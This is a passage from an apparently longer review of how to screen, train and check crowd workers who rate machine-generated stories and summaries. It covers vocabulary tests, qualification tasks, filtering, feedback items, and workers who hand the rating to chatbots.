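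Asking workers for their native language adds a little information, but they have a reason to lie when the answer decides whether they get paid work. Honest people also misjudge their own ability. *Self-evaluations and the language of the beholder* found that bilingual adults' ratings of their own skill in a language depended on both their test performance and how attached they felt to the language.

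### What a five-minute vocabulary test measures

Karpinska and colleagues did not specify which language test to use. LexTALE, the Lexical Test for Advanced Learners of English, is an obvious candidate. Lemhöfer and Broersma (2012) presented it in *Introducing LexTALE*. It takes about five minutes. Participants see 60 strings of letters, one at a time, and decide whether each is an English word. Forty are real words, such as "scornful" and "ablaze", and 20 are invented but look English, such as "mensible" and "pulsh" (examples from *Assessing partial errors via analog gaming keyboards in response conflict tasks*, a psychology experiment that used the test). Participants should answer yes if they recognise a word, even if they don't know what it means, and no if they are unsure.

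The score averages two percentages:

LexTALE score = (% of real words accepted + % of invented words rejected) ÷ 2

Someone who accepts 34 of the 40 real words (85%) and rejects 16 of the 20 invented ones (80%) scores 82.5. A worker who presses yes every time gets 40 of the 60 answers right, or 67%, but scores 50, because the formula weights real and invented words equally. *Chinese translation norms for 1,429 English words* treats scores above 80 as advanced, 60 to 80 as upper intermediate, and anything below 60 as lower intermediate. Someone guessing at random would reach 60 about one time in twelve and 80 almost never.

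LexTALE tests word recognition, which is only part of reading. Lemhöfer and Broersma tested 72 Dutch and 87 Korean speakers to compare LexTALE with translation exercises and the Quick Placement Test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions and takes 30 to 40 minutes. The gaming-keyboard study cites their results, in which LexTALE scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the placement test and 0.75 with translation. A correlation of 0.63 means that LexTALE scores account for about 40% of the variation in placement scores.

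In a later replication, *The LexTALE as a measure of L2 global proficiency*, Puig-Mayenco, Chaouch-Orozco and colleagues (2023) gave LexTALE and the placement test to 288 native speakers of Spanish and 266 of Chinese, and found only low to moderate correlations. They also found that 89% of the 551 studies using LexTALE had included people below the advanced level its designers intended it for. Crowd workers may well include such people.

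*LexKO*, which introduces a similar test for Korean, explains that the correlations are limited because such tests measure how many written words people recognise, not how deeply they know them or how well they handle grammar. A worker could recognise all 40 words and still lose track of who "she" is in a story. For story ratings, a requester could add a short passage and ask who did what, which is closer to the reading needed to rate coherence.

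Native speakers should take the test as well. *Cognitive and linguistic abilities and perceptual restoration of missing speech* notes that they don't always score at the top of the scale. That study gave people only two seconds per item, to measure how quickly they recognised words. In a crowd study, the same limit would make it harder to look words up.

### Vocabulary scores and rating quality

There is little direct evidence that people with higher vocabulary scores rate text better. Perhaps the nearest comes from *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification*, a project that recorded the brain activity and eye movements of people reading English sentences. It reports each person's LexTALE score alongside their accuracy in answering comprehension questions and in labelling the relations described in the sentences. Four of the participants show how loosely these can go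 together:

| Participant | LexTALE | Comprehension | Relation labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAC | 76.25% | 82.61% | 83.85% |
| YAG | 93.75% | 91.30% | 56.92% |
| YAK | 100.00% | 74.07% | 96.41% |
| YRK | 85.00% | 97.83% | 96.15% |

YAG knew the words and understood the sentences but was by far the weakest of these four at labelling. Perhaps she misunderstood the instructions, which a vocabulary test wouldn't detect. But the participants averaged 88.54% on LexTALE, so nearly all of them knew English well. Small differences in vocabulary may hardly matter among such people, while the difference between a score of 50 and a score of 90 could matter a great deal. The evidence does not rule out using the test to exclude people who can barely read the stories, but it gives no reason to prefer a worker who scored 95 to one who scored 85.

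A requester could find out whether a test helps with her own task by giving it to every worker and excluding nobody. If high scorers lowered their relevance ratings more than low scorers did when a story appeared with the wrong prompt, the test would be worth using.

### From 200 workers to 12

A qualification task avoids some of this guesswork because workers have to show that they can rate text. Zhang and colleagues tried the most elaborate version on summaries of news articles. They first used platform filters to admit only US workers with more than 1,000 approved HITs and an approval rate of at least 99%, then gave four groups of 50 workers a qualification task.

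The task opened with definitions and practice examples, and workers had to summarise the instructions in their own words. They then read three articles, each with one summary, and answered yes or no on six points:

- whether they could understand the summary
- whether it avoided repeating information
- whether its grammar and spelling were correct
- whether it was clear and logically organised
- whether everything in it came from the article
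- whether it included what mattered most and left out what didn't

The researchers compared the answers with their own. The third article came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Workers who failed it went into a "block" group. Those who passed got a gold grade if they made no mistakes, silver for one mistake and bronze for more than one. Only gold and silver workers could continue.

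The workers moved on to an endurance task of ten HITs, each taking about five minutes. In each HIT, they read an article and rated from 1 to 10 how well each of four summaries captured the important information. The table shows how many workers remained after each step, including the rating task that followed.

| Step | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Took the qualification task | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
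| Earned gold (8) or silver (18) | 26 |
| Started the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished all ten HITs | 12 |
| Finished the later 30-HIT rating task within a week | 8 |

Most of those who paid attention still failed. Of the 138 who passed the attention check, 112 made at least two mistakes. That sounds damning, but the pass mark was severe for questions that involve judgment. If each of the 18 answers has the same independent chance of matching the researchers', the chance of passing is:

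| Chance of matching on each answer | Gold | Silver | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 38% | 77% |
| 90% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 10% |

A worker who agrees with the researchers nine times out of ten would therefore fail more often than not. Requesters can make a test depend less on luck by adding questions and lowering the pass mark, although a longer test takes more of the workers' time.

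The endurance task didn't test quality, because workers only had to finish it. Of the 14 who dropped out at this stage, half never started. One of the 12 who finished was the hasty worker from the opening section. This worker had earned a silver grade, so careful work on the qualification task didn't guarantee careful work afterwards.

### What the screening bought

Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 workers a different task with 30 HITs. Each HIT showed a reference summary and four other summaries. For each of the four, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much of its information appeared in the reference and how much of the reference's information it contained. The eight workers who finished had an alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 for the 276 unscreened workers.

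The difference is too large to dismiss, but the test may not explain all of it. The eight screened workers had seen practice examples, already rated 40 summaries and been willing to finish two long tasks. The unscreened workers completed about two HITs each, and some might have agreed more after as much practice.

Eight workers from CloudResearch, a company that supplies vetted MTurk workers, had an agreement score of 0.513 without going through the researchers' qualification and endurance tasks. A requester could therefore get nearly the same agreement as with those tasks by paying someone else to vet workers.

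Researchers can also admit workers without a test and filter them afterwards, for example with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). The model assumes that each worker sometimes gives the right answer and at other times picks one out of habit. It estimates how often each worker answers out of habit from the pattern of agreement between workers. Researchers then keep the workers whose estimated competence is above a chosen threshold. The next table compares the approaches, with MACE at the most lenient of three thresholds.

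| | Screening beforehand | MACE afterwards | CloudResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 200 | 276 | 45 |
| Share kept | 4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Workers per HIT | 8 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Alpha | 0.534 | 0.380 | 0.513 |
| Cost per worker | $27 | $175 | $31 |

MACE was expensive because the researchers bought 20 sets of ratings for every HIT and kept an average of 2.4. Zhang and colleagues also treated the median ratings from each random group of five unscreened workers as those of a single rater, which raised alpha to 0.188 without removing anyone.

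The alpha after the qualification task is better evidence than the alpha after MACE. MACE filters by agreement, and any such filter is almost bound to raise alpha. The qualification task used different questions from the final ratings, so workers who passed it would not automatically agree more in those ratings.

Removing workers who disagree has had mixed results in other studies. In *LC-Score* (2023), 26 MTurk workers compared texts by how hard they were to understand. Dropping those who agreed least with the others did not raise split-half reliability at any cut-off tested. *SherLIiC* (2019), whose workers judged whether one statement follows from another, required a test in advance and still found that some workers often disagreed with the majority. It removed anyone who matched the majority less than 80% of the time and collected replacements.

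*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.139 for MTurk workers who rated explanations and 0.721 for research assistants who had passed a five-item qualification test. This is better evidence for hiring research assistants than for testing crowd workers, because the assistants were different people in a different working relationship with the researchers, and most of them passed the test at the first attempt.

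### Agreement without correctness

Questions about whether two summaries contain the same information mostly have right answers, so experts can check them. On the 50 questions that Zhang and colleagues checked this way, the screened workers' correlation with the experts was only 0.03. It was little better for CloudResearch workers (0.08) and the workers MACE selected (0.10). This measure provides no evidence that screening made the ratings more correct.

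Some of the screened workers' mistakes were obvious. In one pair, the reference summary described how rare it is for a chief executive to avoid the press, and the other summary stated only that Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight. The workers gave a median score of 5, the highest possible, for how much of the second summary appeared in the first, while the experts gave 1. For two almost identical sentences about red panda cubs born on the Isle of Man, the workers gave 2 and the experts gave 5.

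The reported correlation may be too low, though. With 50 questions, a correlation of 0.03 should have an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31. The paper's interval is much wider, from −0.61 to 0.65, which is what ten questions would give. The appendix lists each group's median scores for all 50 questions, and the rank correlation between the screened workers' scores and the experts' is about 0.3. If the listed scores are right, the workers' answers were related to the experts', but only weakly. GPT-4's reported correlation with the experts was 0.83, the highest of the language models tested.

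A comparison of two groups of workers gives further evidence that high agreement can mislead. Within each HIT, the researchers correlated the scores of the workers they had screened with those of the workers MACE had selected. The average correlations were slightly negative, from −0.06 to −0.23 depending on the threshold. Workers agreed within each group but not across the two, so at least one group must often have been wrong.

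The mismatch between the test and the job may be part of the cause. Workers qualified by answering yes-or-no questions about an article and its summary, but then had to compare two summaries in both directions. The directions are easy to confuse, and the test had not covered this. Zhang and colleagues suggest basing the screening on the real task and adding a check for correctness. For story ratings, the test would then use a few stories with known contradictions or mismatched prompts instead of general questions about good writing.

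### A skill test for image ratings

Otani and colleagues measured the effect of each extra filter, using images instead of stories. Their MTurk workers rated 200 captioned images, half of them real photographs and half made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. Workers rated fidelity (how real an image looked) and alignment (how well it matched its caption). Three workers rated each image, and nobody could rate more than 40.

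Workers in every group had confirmed that they were adults willing to see offensive content. One group also needed 5,000 completed HITs and a 99% approval rate. Another had to meet those conditions and be in an English-speaking country, and a third had to meet all of these and pass a three-question skill test. The last group needed only Amazon's Masters status besides the adult-content confirmation. The table also gives the difference between the average scores of real and generated images, calculated from the paper's results.

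| Filters | Alpha, fidelity | Alpha, alignment | Real minus generated, fidelity | Real minus generated, alignment | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 12 s |
| Experience and location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 16 s |
| Experience, location and skill test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1.61 | 0.44 | 20 s |
| Masters status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 0.63 | 25 s |

Adding the skill test raised agreement on alignment from 0.26 to 0.40. Workers also took slightly longer, which could mean they were more careful. But they did not get better at telling real images from generated ones, since the gap between their ratings of the two stayed the same for fidelity and shrank for alignment. Reporting only agreement on alignment would have made the test look much more useful than it was.

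The test also shrank the pool of workers so much that collecting the ratings took too long, so Otani and colleagues used Masters status instead for the rest of their study. Masters status is no longer available now that MTurk has closed, and the LongEval trial with planted mistakes showed that it never guaranteed good work.

The location filter seems to have had a surprisingly strong effect, since the fidelity gap was much larger with it and both alphas more than doubled. But each combination was run only once, and with a limit of 40 images per worker, as few as 15 people could have supplied all 600 ratings. The 2021 story ratings varied widely between days even with the same filters, so these differences are at most suggestive.

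### Checking workers during the task

Workers can pass a test and then stop trying, so some requesters hide checks among the real items. In *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), for example, annotators had to keep a score of 70% on quiz questions mixed in with the items. This works when the requester knows the answers. For quality ratings, requesters commonly include an excellent text and check whether workers give it a high score, but anyone who gives everything a high score will pass.

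Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, avoided this problem by including a deliberately bad chatbot. Each MTurk worker had a typed conversation with each of six chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. Five were ordinary systems. The sixth picked its replies at random from old conversations, and the researchers' program replaced part of each reply with words from elsewhere. After each conversation, workers rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that the chatbot was interesting or stayed on topic.

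The researchers then tested whether each worker had scored the damaged chatbot significantly lower than the other five, and removed everyone whose p-value was 0.05 or more. Workers who noticed that one conversation made no sense could pass however strict or generous they were, even if they disagreed with experts or other workers.

| Run | Workers | Passed | Minutes per conversation, passed | Minutes per conversation, failed |
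|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of topic, first run | 249 | 69.5% | 6.53 | 7.04 |
| Free choice of topic, repeat | 248 | 56.0% | 6.87 | 7.58 |
| Topic supplied | 248 | 69.0% | 6.60 | 6.70 |

In all three runs, the workers who failed took slightly longer on average than those who passed, so a minimum time would probably have missed many of the workers who failed.

Pairs of workers who failed the filter showed almost no consistent agreement. Among pairs who passed, the most common correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7. This is better evidence for the filter than a rise in agreement after removing workers who disagreed with the others, because the filter never compared workers with each other. When Ji and colleagues repeated the free-topic experiment, the overall scores of the ten systems correlated at 0.969 with those from the first run. The correlation was lowest, at 0.646, for ratings of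 how robotic the chatbots seemed.

The high correlation shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed. Each system's score averaged more than 700 ratings, and an average of that many ratings can be stable even if many of them are careless.

Passing is also easier than the significance test suggests, because the seven ratings of a conversation are not independent. Someone in a bad mood may mark down all seven. If a careless worker scores one of the six conversations much lower than the rest, there is a one-in-six chance that it is the damaged one. Using several damaged items would make passing by luck less likely. For instance, a worker could rate ten stories, five sound and five spoiled by sentences from other stories. If the requester randomly pairs each sound story with a spoiled one beforehand, someone who rates without reading and never gives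 both stories in a pair the same score has a 1 in 32 chance of scoring the spoiled story lower in all five pairs.

If a rating test uses deliberately damaged texts, the errors must suit the ability the requester wants to check. Random sentences will catch workers who don't read, but skimmers who miss contradictions may still notice the nonsense and pass. A contradiction, such as a dead brother who later drives the narrator home, is a better test of close reading. Some careful readers will miss it too, so the requester should first find out how often people she trusts notice it.

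## Training tasks and calibration

A worker who misses a contradiction in a story, such as a dead brother driving the narrator home, may be careless or may not know that the requester cares about contradictions. Screening would exclude the worker in either case, but training could help a worker who misunderstood the job to rate differently.

Training and screening are easy to confuse because many training tasks end with a quiz, and requesters dismiss workers who fail it. Training can also screen workers without a quiz. Suppose half of 100 workers catch 80% of planted contradictions and the other half catch 40%, for an average of 60%. A training task teaches them nothing, but 30 of the weaker workers get bored and leave. The remaining 70 catch 69% on average, and the requester could mistake the rise of nine percentage points for learning. To measure learning, a researcher has to assign workers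 to training at random and report how many left each group.

### Noticing faults and using the scale

Workers can learn what to look for in a text, and they can learn how to use the rating scale. In this hypothetical example, an expert and two workers rate four stories for coherence:

| Story | Expert | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 5 |

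Both workers' averages are one point away from the expert's 3.5. Worker 1 put the stories in the right order but is stricter than the expert. Sample stories showing what a 2 and a 5 mean in this study might be enough to correct that. Worker 2 missed whatever is wrong with story D. Telling this worker to be a point stricter would correct the average, but the ratings would be just as useless, so this worker needs practice in finding faults.

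Learning to use the scale matters most when different people rate different systems, because differences in the raters' strictness don't cancel out. Contradictions that raters miss distort the comparison whether the same people or different people rate the systems.

### How long raters take to settle

The recommendation to use training tasks came from interviews. All three teachers who rated stories for Karpinska and colleagues said they needed 10 to 20 stories, on average, to calibrate their ratings. Most crowd workers in the same study rated only one or two. If the teachers' estimates were right and crowd workers need a similar number, most of the workers stopped long before their ratings had settled.

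At the teachers' average of about 70 seconds a story, a warm-up of 10 to 20 stories takes 12 to 23 minutes. At $14 an hour, the requester would pay each worker $2.70 to $5.40 for practice, but only 40 cents for rating two stories afterward. A warm-up this long makes financial sense only for workers who will go on to rate dozens of stories.

The evidence for the 10-to-20 figure is also thin. It comes from three people describing their own experience, and raters can feel more settled without becoming more accurate.

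The teachers also said they had to recalibrate when they moved on to GPT-2's stories, because these were so much worse. If raters adjust to the stories they are reading, practicing on one system's stories could make their ratings of that system more consistent but less useful for comparing it with another. Practice stories should cover the whole range of quality in the study, including the worst system's output. The teachers thought seeing human stories beside GPT-2's would have made calibration easier, and they asked for a standard rubric.

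Zhang and colleagues had workers rate 40 summaries in ten HITs, then recalculated agreement without the first two HITs to check whether workers needed time to warm up. Agreement barely changed for both the workers with the best test results and those who had made one mistake.

This is evidence against a short warm-up effect, at least for workers like these. Their qualification task had included practice examples, so their ratings may have become steady before the main task. Two HITs contained only eight summaries, so if raters need 10 to 20 texts to settle, some unsteady ratings would have stayed in the data after the cut. A better check would compare the first 20 ratings with the last 20, using texts in random order and workers who had no practice.

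### Three short trainings for spotting GPT-3

Clark and colleagues ran the largest experiment on training crowd workers to judge generated text. After finding that untrained workers could not tell GPT-3's writing from people's, they repeated the task with new MTurk workers, who first completed one of three short trainings. Each worker then judged five texts of one type (stories, news articles or recipes) on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Each combination of training and text type had 130 workers, for a total of 390 per training and 1,170 overall.

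One group of evaluators read longer instructions that named repetition and factual errors as useful signs of machine-generated text and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. This training took the least work to provide, but evaluators could ignore it more easily than the other kinds.

Another group practised on three example texts. For each one, workers guessed whether a person or a machine had written it, then saw the correct answer and a short explanation of the clues. The comparison group saw the same three texts, each paired with a text from the opposite source that began with the same prompt. They guessed which one the machine had written, then saw the answer and the same explanation.

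| Training | Pay | Accuracy | Krippendorff's alpha, by type of text | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 50% |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 0.52 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 49% |
| Three examples | $1.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 65% |
| Three comparisons | $2.25 | 0.53 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 53% |

Only the examples produced a significant improvement in accuracy, and the gain was just five percentage points. Workers who had practised on them were still wrong 45% of the time. They also became much more confident, with their share of "definitely" answers rising by about 14 percentage points.

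The comparisons cost the most and did no better than the examples. This is a little surprising given how much side-by-side presentation helped in the 2021 story ratings, but these workers saw pairs only during practice and then judged single texts. They may have learned to compare texts without learning to judge one on its own.

Agreement was again a poor guide to accuracy. Workers who read the instructions and then judged stories had the highest alpha in the experiment, 0.11, but were right 50% of the time. Those who judged stories after seeing the examples had an alpha of 0.06 and were right 57% of the time.

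The gain from the examples was largest for stories, where accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.57. It rose from 0.50 to 0.56 for recipes and from 0.51 to 0.53 for news. None of these increases was significant on its own. The paper's figures also make it possible to work out how often workers called each kind of text machine-written, assuming that they saw equal numbers of both:

| Type of text | GPT-3 texts called machine, untrained | After examples | Human texts called machine, untrained | After examples |
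|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 36% | 53% | 40% | 40% |
| News | 37% | 45% | 32% | 39% |
| Recipes | 34% | 51% | 34% | 39% |

With stories, the workers who had seen examples caught many more of GPT-3's texts without mislabeling human-written ones more often, which suggests they had learned what to look for. With news, they called both kinds of text machine-written more often, by almost the same amount. They had mostly become more suspicious, which changed how they used the scale but barely helped them tell the texts apart. Recipes fell in between. One training task can evidently both improve workers' ability to distinguish texts and shift how they use the scale, in proportions that depend on the material.

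The workers' explanations changed more than their accuracy did. The researchers labelled 150 comments from the examples group in the same way as they had labelled the untrained workers' comments:

| Subject of the comment | No training | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Form, such as spelling or style | 47% | 33% |
| Content | 25% | 50% |
| What machines can or can't do | 28% | 18% |

The doubling of comments about content is probably the paper's most encouraging result for someone collecting coherence ratings, because it suggests that practice on fifteen or so sentences can get workers to read for meaning. But it may exaggerate the change in how workers read. They had just seen three explanations by the researchers, and some may have copied that kind of reason without reading any differently.

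The untrained workers came from the earlier experiment, and the tasks offered different pay, so the groups may also have differed before training, like the workers who rated the same stories on different days in 2021. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the result, though, because the comparison task paid the most and its workers were less accurate than those who saw the examples.

Clark and colleagues also tried more demanding training, in which workers rewrote generated text to make it seem more human. Fewer than 30% stayed to the end, and the researchers rejected more than half of the work. They abandoned this training, at least for MTurk at that price. They recommend practice with examples for requesters who must use small batches of crowd work.

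### Spotting a machine and judging quality

A worker can get better at recognising GPT-3's writing without getting better at judging whether a story is good. To recognise it, the worker needs only a reliable clue, which may have nothing to do with quality. For example, if a model's stories often end with a reconciliation, a worker who notices this can identify many of them, even though the ending may suit the story. Some clues that a person wrote a story, such as typing errors, are faults.

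Training workers to detect machine-written text could even harm their quality ratings. Workers who believe that a machine wrote a story may mark it down for that reason, and better detection would let them do so more consistently. The system whose output was easiest to recognise would then lose points regardless of how well it wrote.

An experiment in Czech shows that the two judgments can differ. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native speakers pairs of short passages that continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. For each of 17 pairs, participants chose the passage that was easier to read, then the one they thought a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the correct answer after every pair or to see their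 results only at the end.

Participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer also rose by about 5% with each further pair, which would take someone from roughly 54% to 73% accuracy over 16 more pairs. The participants without feedback showed no significant improvement.

Feedback also made confidence more informative. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups, but high confidence went with high accuracy only in the group that got feedback. Without feedback, people were wrong more often when they were more certain, and at the highest confidence level they did worse than chance. A few were almost consistently wrong, probably because they had settled on a mistaken rule and never found out.

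The readability answers are the most relevant for collecting quality ratings. Without feedback, participants tended to assume that the passage that read better was the human one. Their odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when they had found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4, so the group that was better at spotting GPT-4o relied less on how well a passage read. That is sensible for identifying the author, but it would not improve readability ratings.

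This experiment gives firmer evidence of learning than the one with GPT-3, because the researchers assigned the two groups at random and showed both the same kind of material. It is also relevant to the idea that raters only need to warm up. Without feedback, seeing 17 pairs made no measurable difference to accuracy, and that number is within the range of 10 to 20 that the teachers mentioned. Raters might still come to use a rating scale more consistently through exposure alone, even if they get no better at detecting machine text. The participants were mostly volunteers and students from a university's pool, with an average age of 24. Crowd workers paid per item may take less interest in the answers.

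The same design would work for quality. A researcher could randomly assign raters to practice stories with feedback, the same stories without feedback, or no practice, then ask all of them to rate new stories with planted contradictions. The difference between the two practice groups would measure the effect of feedback, and the difference between practice without feedback and no practice would measure the effect of practice alone.

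Experience outside the task may also matter. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) used expert annotators from Upwork and found that such people detect AI-generated text accurately and robustly. Their experience was not a training task, and people who choose to write with ChatGPT every day may differ from others in ways that practice wouldn't reproduce. Among the Czech participants, how often people used AI did not significantly predict their accuracy in either group. Both results could be true if using a model for writing, which involves reading a lot of its prose, teaches more than using AI in general. Requesters could screen workers for frequent ChatGPT use, but this would be risky if those workers are also more likely to have the model do the rating task.

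### Training with a gate

Three practice items may be too few for a job with complicated rules. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which MTurk workers who disagreed about an answer discussed it in a chat window. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence supports the claim that someone lived in a particular place. The official rules are not obvious. For example, they allow workers to conclude that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city.

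In early trials, workers got the instructions and one sample problem that they could attempt repeatedly. Many rushed through, and their discussions showed that they had not understood the rules. Filtering people by their answers to questions with known answers did not solve the problem either, because it taught them nothing. Chen and colleagues then switched to gated instruction, which trains and selects in one procedure:

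1. The worker reads one rule and answers a question about it straight away.
2. The worker sees feedback on the answer, then moves on to the next rule.
3. After the last rule, the worker takes a quiz.
4. A worker who scores below the pass mark repeats the training, with the quiz questions in a new order.
5. A worker who runs out of attempts has to leave.

For the task about where people lived, the quiz had six questions and workers had two attempts. Successful workers received $1 for the training.

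Allowing a second attempt gives slow learners a fair chance, but it also makes the test easier to pass by luck. Someone with a 50% chance of passing each attempt has a 75% chance of passing at least one of two independent attempts, even if they learn nothing in between. Passing on new questions would be better evidence of learning than passing on the old ones in a different order.

The paper reports that workers' accuracy on this task improved by 16.7 points after they discussed their answers with each other. This improvement does not measure the effect of the training. All of the workers had already passed the gate, so the experiment does not show what the gate contributed.

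Gated instruction left some misunderstandings in place. When workers changed their answers during discussions with partners, 18% of the changes came from learning something about the rules. Discussion is a slow way to train people, however. Each one took nearly four minutes of worker time on average, partly because workers had to wait for their partners to reply.

A training task that workers must pass suits questions they can answer by applying rules. A requester could teach workers that a story is irrelevant if it ignores the prompt's main event, and then test them on clear cases. Doing the same for likability would teach workers to report the requester's taste instead of their own.

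### Feedback while people work

Workers may forget their training or stop trying once it ends, so requesters can mix items with known answers into the job and show workers the right answer after each one. Researchers call these items visible gold, as opposed to the usual hidden checks.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested several versions on a task unlike story rating, in which MTurk workers drew boxes around every face in a photograph. After a visible gold item, workers saw the correct boxes next to their own and the number of faces they had missed. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones.

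| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 73.7 |
| Feedback at the start only | 75.5 |
| Feedback on one item for every four others | 75.5 |
| Frequent feedback at first, then less and less | 75.7 |
| Regular feedback with a bonus for accuracy | 74.7 |
| Decreasing feedback with bonuses, a running score and blocking | 79.3 |

The timing of the feedback made little difference to average quality, but it affected how long the improvement lasted. Quality fell as workers completed more images if they got no feedback or got it only at the start, but held steady if the feedback continued. This matters for story ratings because the busiest workers supply so many of them, and the effect of an initial training task may have worn off by the time a worker reaches the fiftieth story.

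Feedback alone raised the score by about two points at most, and even that figure includes the effect of warning workers that poor results could exclude them from future tasks. The large improvement came with the final version, which showed workers their running accuracy, paid them more for good work, and blocked anyone who failed three feedback items in a row and had a low overall average. Those workers may have learned more or tried harder, or fewer of them may have been careless. Hettiachchi and colleagues noticed that many workers left after a few images when they met visible gold, and welcomed this as a sign that the checks were driving some people away. These departures may well have improved the data, but they also mean that the improvement is partly due to screening.

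Story ratings mostly have no correct answer, unlike the positions of boxes around faces. For coherence or relevance, a requester could show the range of scores that several experts gave, with their reasons, and correct only workers whose scores fall well outside it. If the experts gave a story 2, 2 and 3, a worker who chose 5 would get useful feedback, and one who chose 3 would not have to change a reasonable opinion.

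The choice of items also affects what workers learn. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which workers sorted items by relevance, with the best results when the feedback items were spread evenly over the possible answers. If four out of five practice stories deserve a low score, workers may learn to give low scores to whatever they read next.

### Feedback in place of a test

*POQue* (Vallurupalli, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) used no qualification test because one might exclude capable workers who had misunderstood the task at first. The MTurk workers read short stories and news passages, then described in their own words how each one ended and how the ending changed the people in it. The usual platform filters still applied, including a 98% approval rate and residence in one of five English-speaking countries.

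The researchers read each worker's first 10 to 30 answers, explained any mistakes, and paid a bonus for the time this took. They eventually kept the work of 163 people and removed the work of 26 others. Ten of the 26 had obviously not tried. The other 16 seemed to be working in good faith but did not follow the instructions even after repeated feedback. These 16 were about 9% of the 179 people who appeared to be trying.

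Vallurupalli and colleagues report that some workers improved over time. The study had no group without feedback, so we can't tell how many would have improved without it. Other workers later checked a random sample of 1,545 answers, and 1,196 (77%) averaged at least 3 out of 5 on each of four checks. That is respectable, but there is no baseline to compare it with.

This kind of personal feedback takes a lot of the researchers' time. Checking ten answers from each of the 163 workers means reading about 1,600, or a fifth of everything they submitted. It is also easier with written answers than with ratings, because a written answer usually shows what the worker has misunderstood, while a 4 for coherence with no explanation does not. Requesters could ask workers to explain each practice rating in one sentence and drop this requirement after training.

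### Two recent studies of text quality

*Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) combined training with several other safeguards. Its 64 annotators read short stories, many of which the researchers had deliberately damaged, and judged language models' advice for improving them. The annotators first worked through a tutorial with detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories chosen at random from a set that experts had already judged.

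After every batch, the researchers checked each annotator's agreement with the others, median time per story and variation in time, and graded the work of anyone who stood out. They discarded the answers of annotators who failed these checks and had other people redo about 360 of them, roughly 6% of the total. Annotators also had to write their own advice for each story before seeing the model's, which gave them a reason to read the story properly.

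The same trained people agreed to very different degrees depending on the question:

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Does the advice praise the story or suggest changes? | 0.95 |
| Is the advice specific to this story? | 0.61 |
| Would the advice improve the story? | 0.40 |
| Does it address the story's biggest problem? | 0.33 |
| Is the story already good enough as it is? | 0.15 |

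The training was the same for every question, so these differences must come mostly from the questions. Annotators could nearly always tell praise from a suggestion, but they had their own views on when a story needs no more work. More training might raise the last figure by teaching everyone the experts' standard, but that would help only if the study is meant to measure that standard.

In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) used a much lighter form of training. German speakers on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdee rated machine translations and summaries by moving sliders between opposite adjectives, such as "simple" and "complicated". Before the real texts, each participant rated a practice text that was clearly good or clearly bad. Participants who rated it in the wrong direction were asked to reconsider.

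The training task takes perhaps a minute and catches participants who have misread the scale or aren't paying attention. The researchers also hoped it would make participants feel slightly watched and therefore more careful. It can't teach the difference between a 4 and a 5, because a rating only has to be on the correct side of the scale. A longer exercise would have been hard to justify when each participant rated only three texts per survey.

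Everyone who completed the survey on summaries started with a practice text, but the researchers still had to clean the data. The 425 participants rated three summaries each, giving about 32 ratings for each of the 40 summaries. The researchers then removed people who finished in four minutes or less, gave identical answers throughout a text or contradicted themselves on repeated questions. This left roughly 10 to 20 ratings per summary, so at least a third of the ratings had been discarded.

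## Workers who use language models to do the task

Time filters, item limits, proficiency tests and training tasks work only if the person who passes them also reads the stories. A worker can pass every test a requester sets, then paste each story into a chatbot and copy its scores onto the form.

A time filter detects workers who rush. It relies on when submissions arrive, so it can't distinguish a worker who spends 50 seconds consulting a chatbot from one who spends 50 seconds reading and rating.

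A cap limits what one account can contribute, but one person may control several accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs. Different people may also rely on the same model. If 30 workers each rate 20 stories by copying one chatbot's scores, the formula for the effective number of workers gives 30, although the 600 ratings are close to the work of a single rater.

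An English test doesn't measure a worker's own English if a model or another person answers it, and the workers with the weakest English have the most reason to get help. Some may use a model only to translate the stories. They still choose the ratings themselves, but they are rating a translation, which may be smoother than the original.

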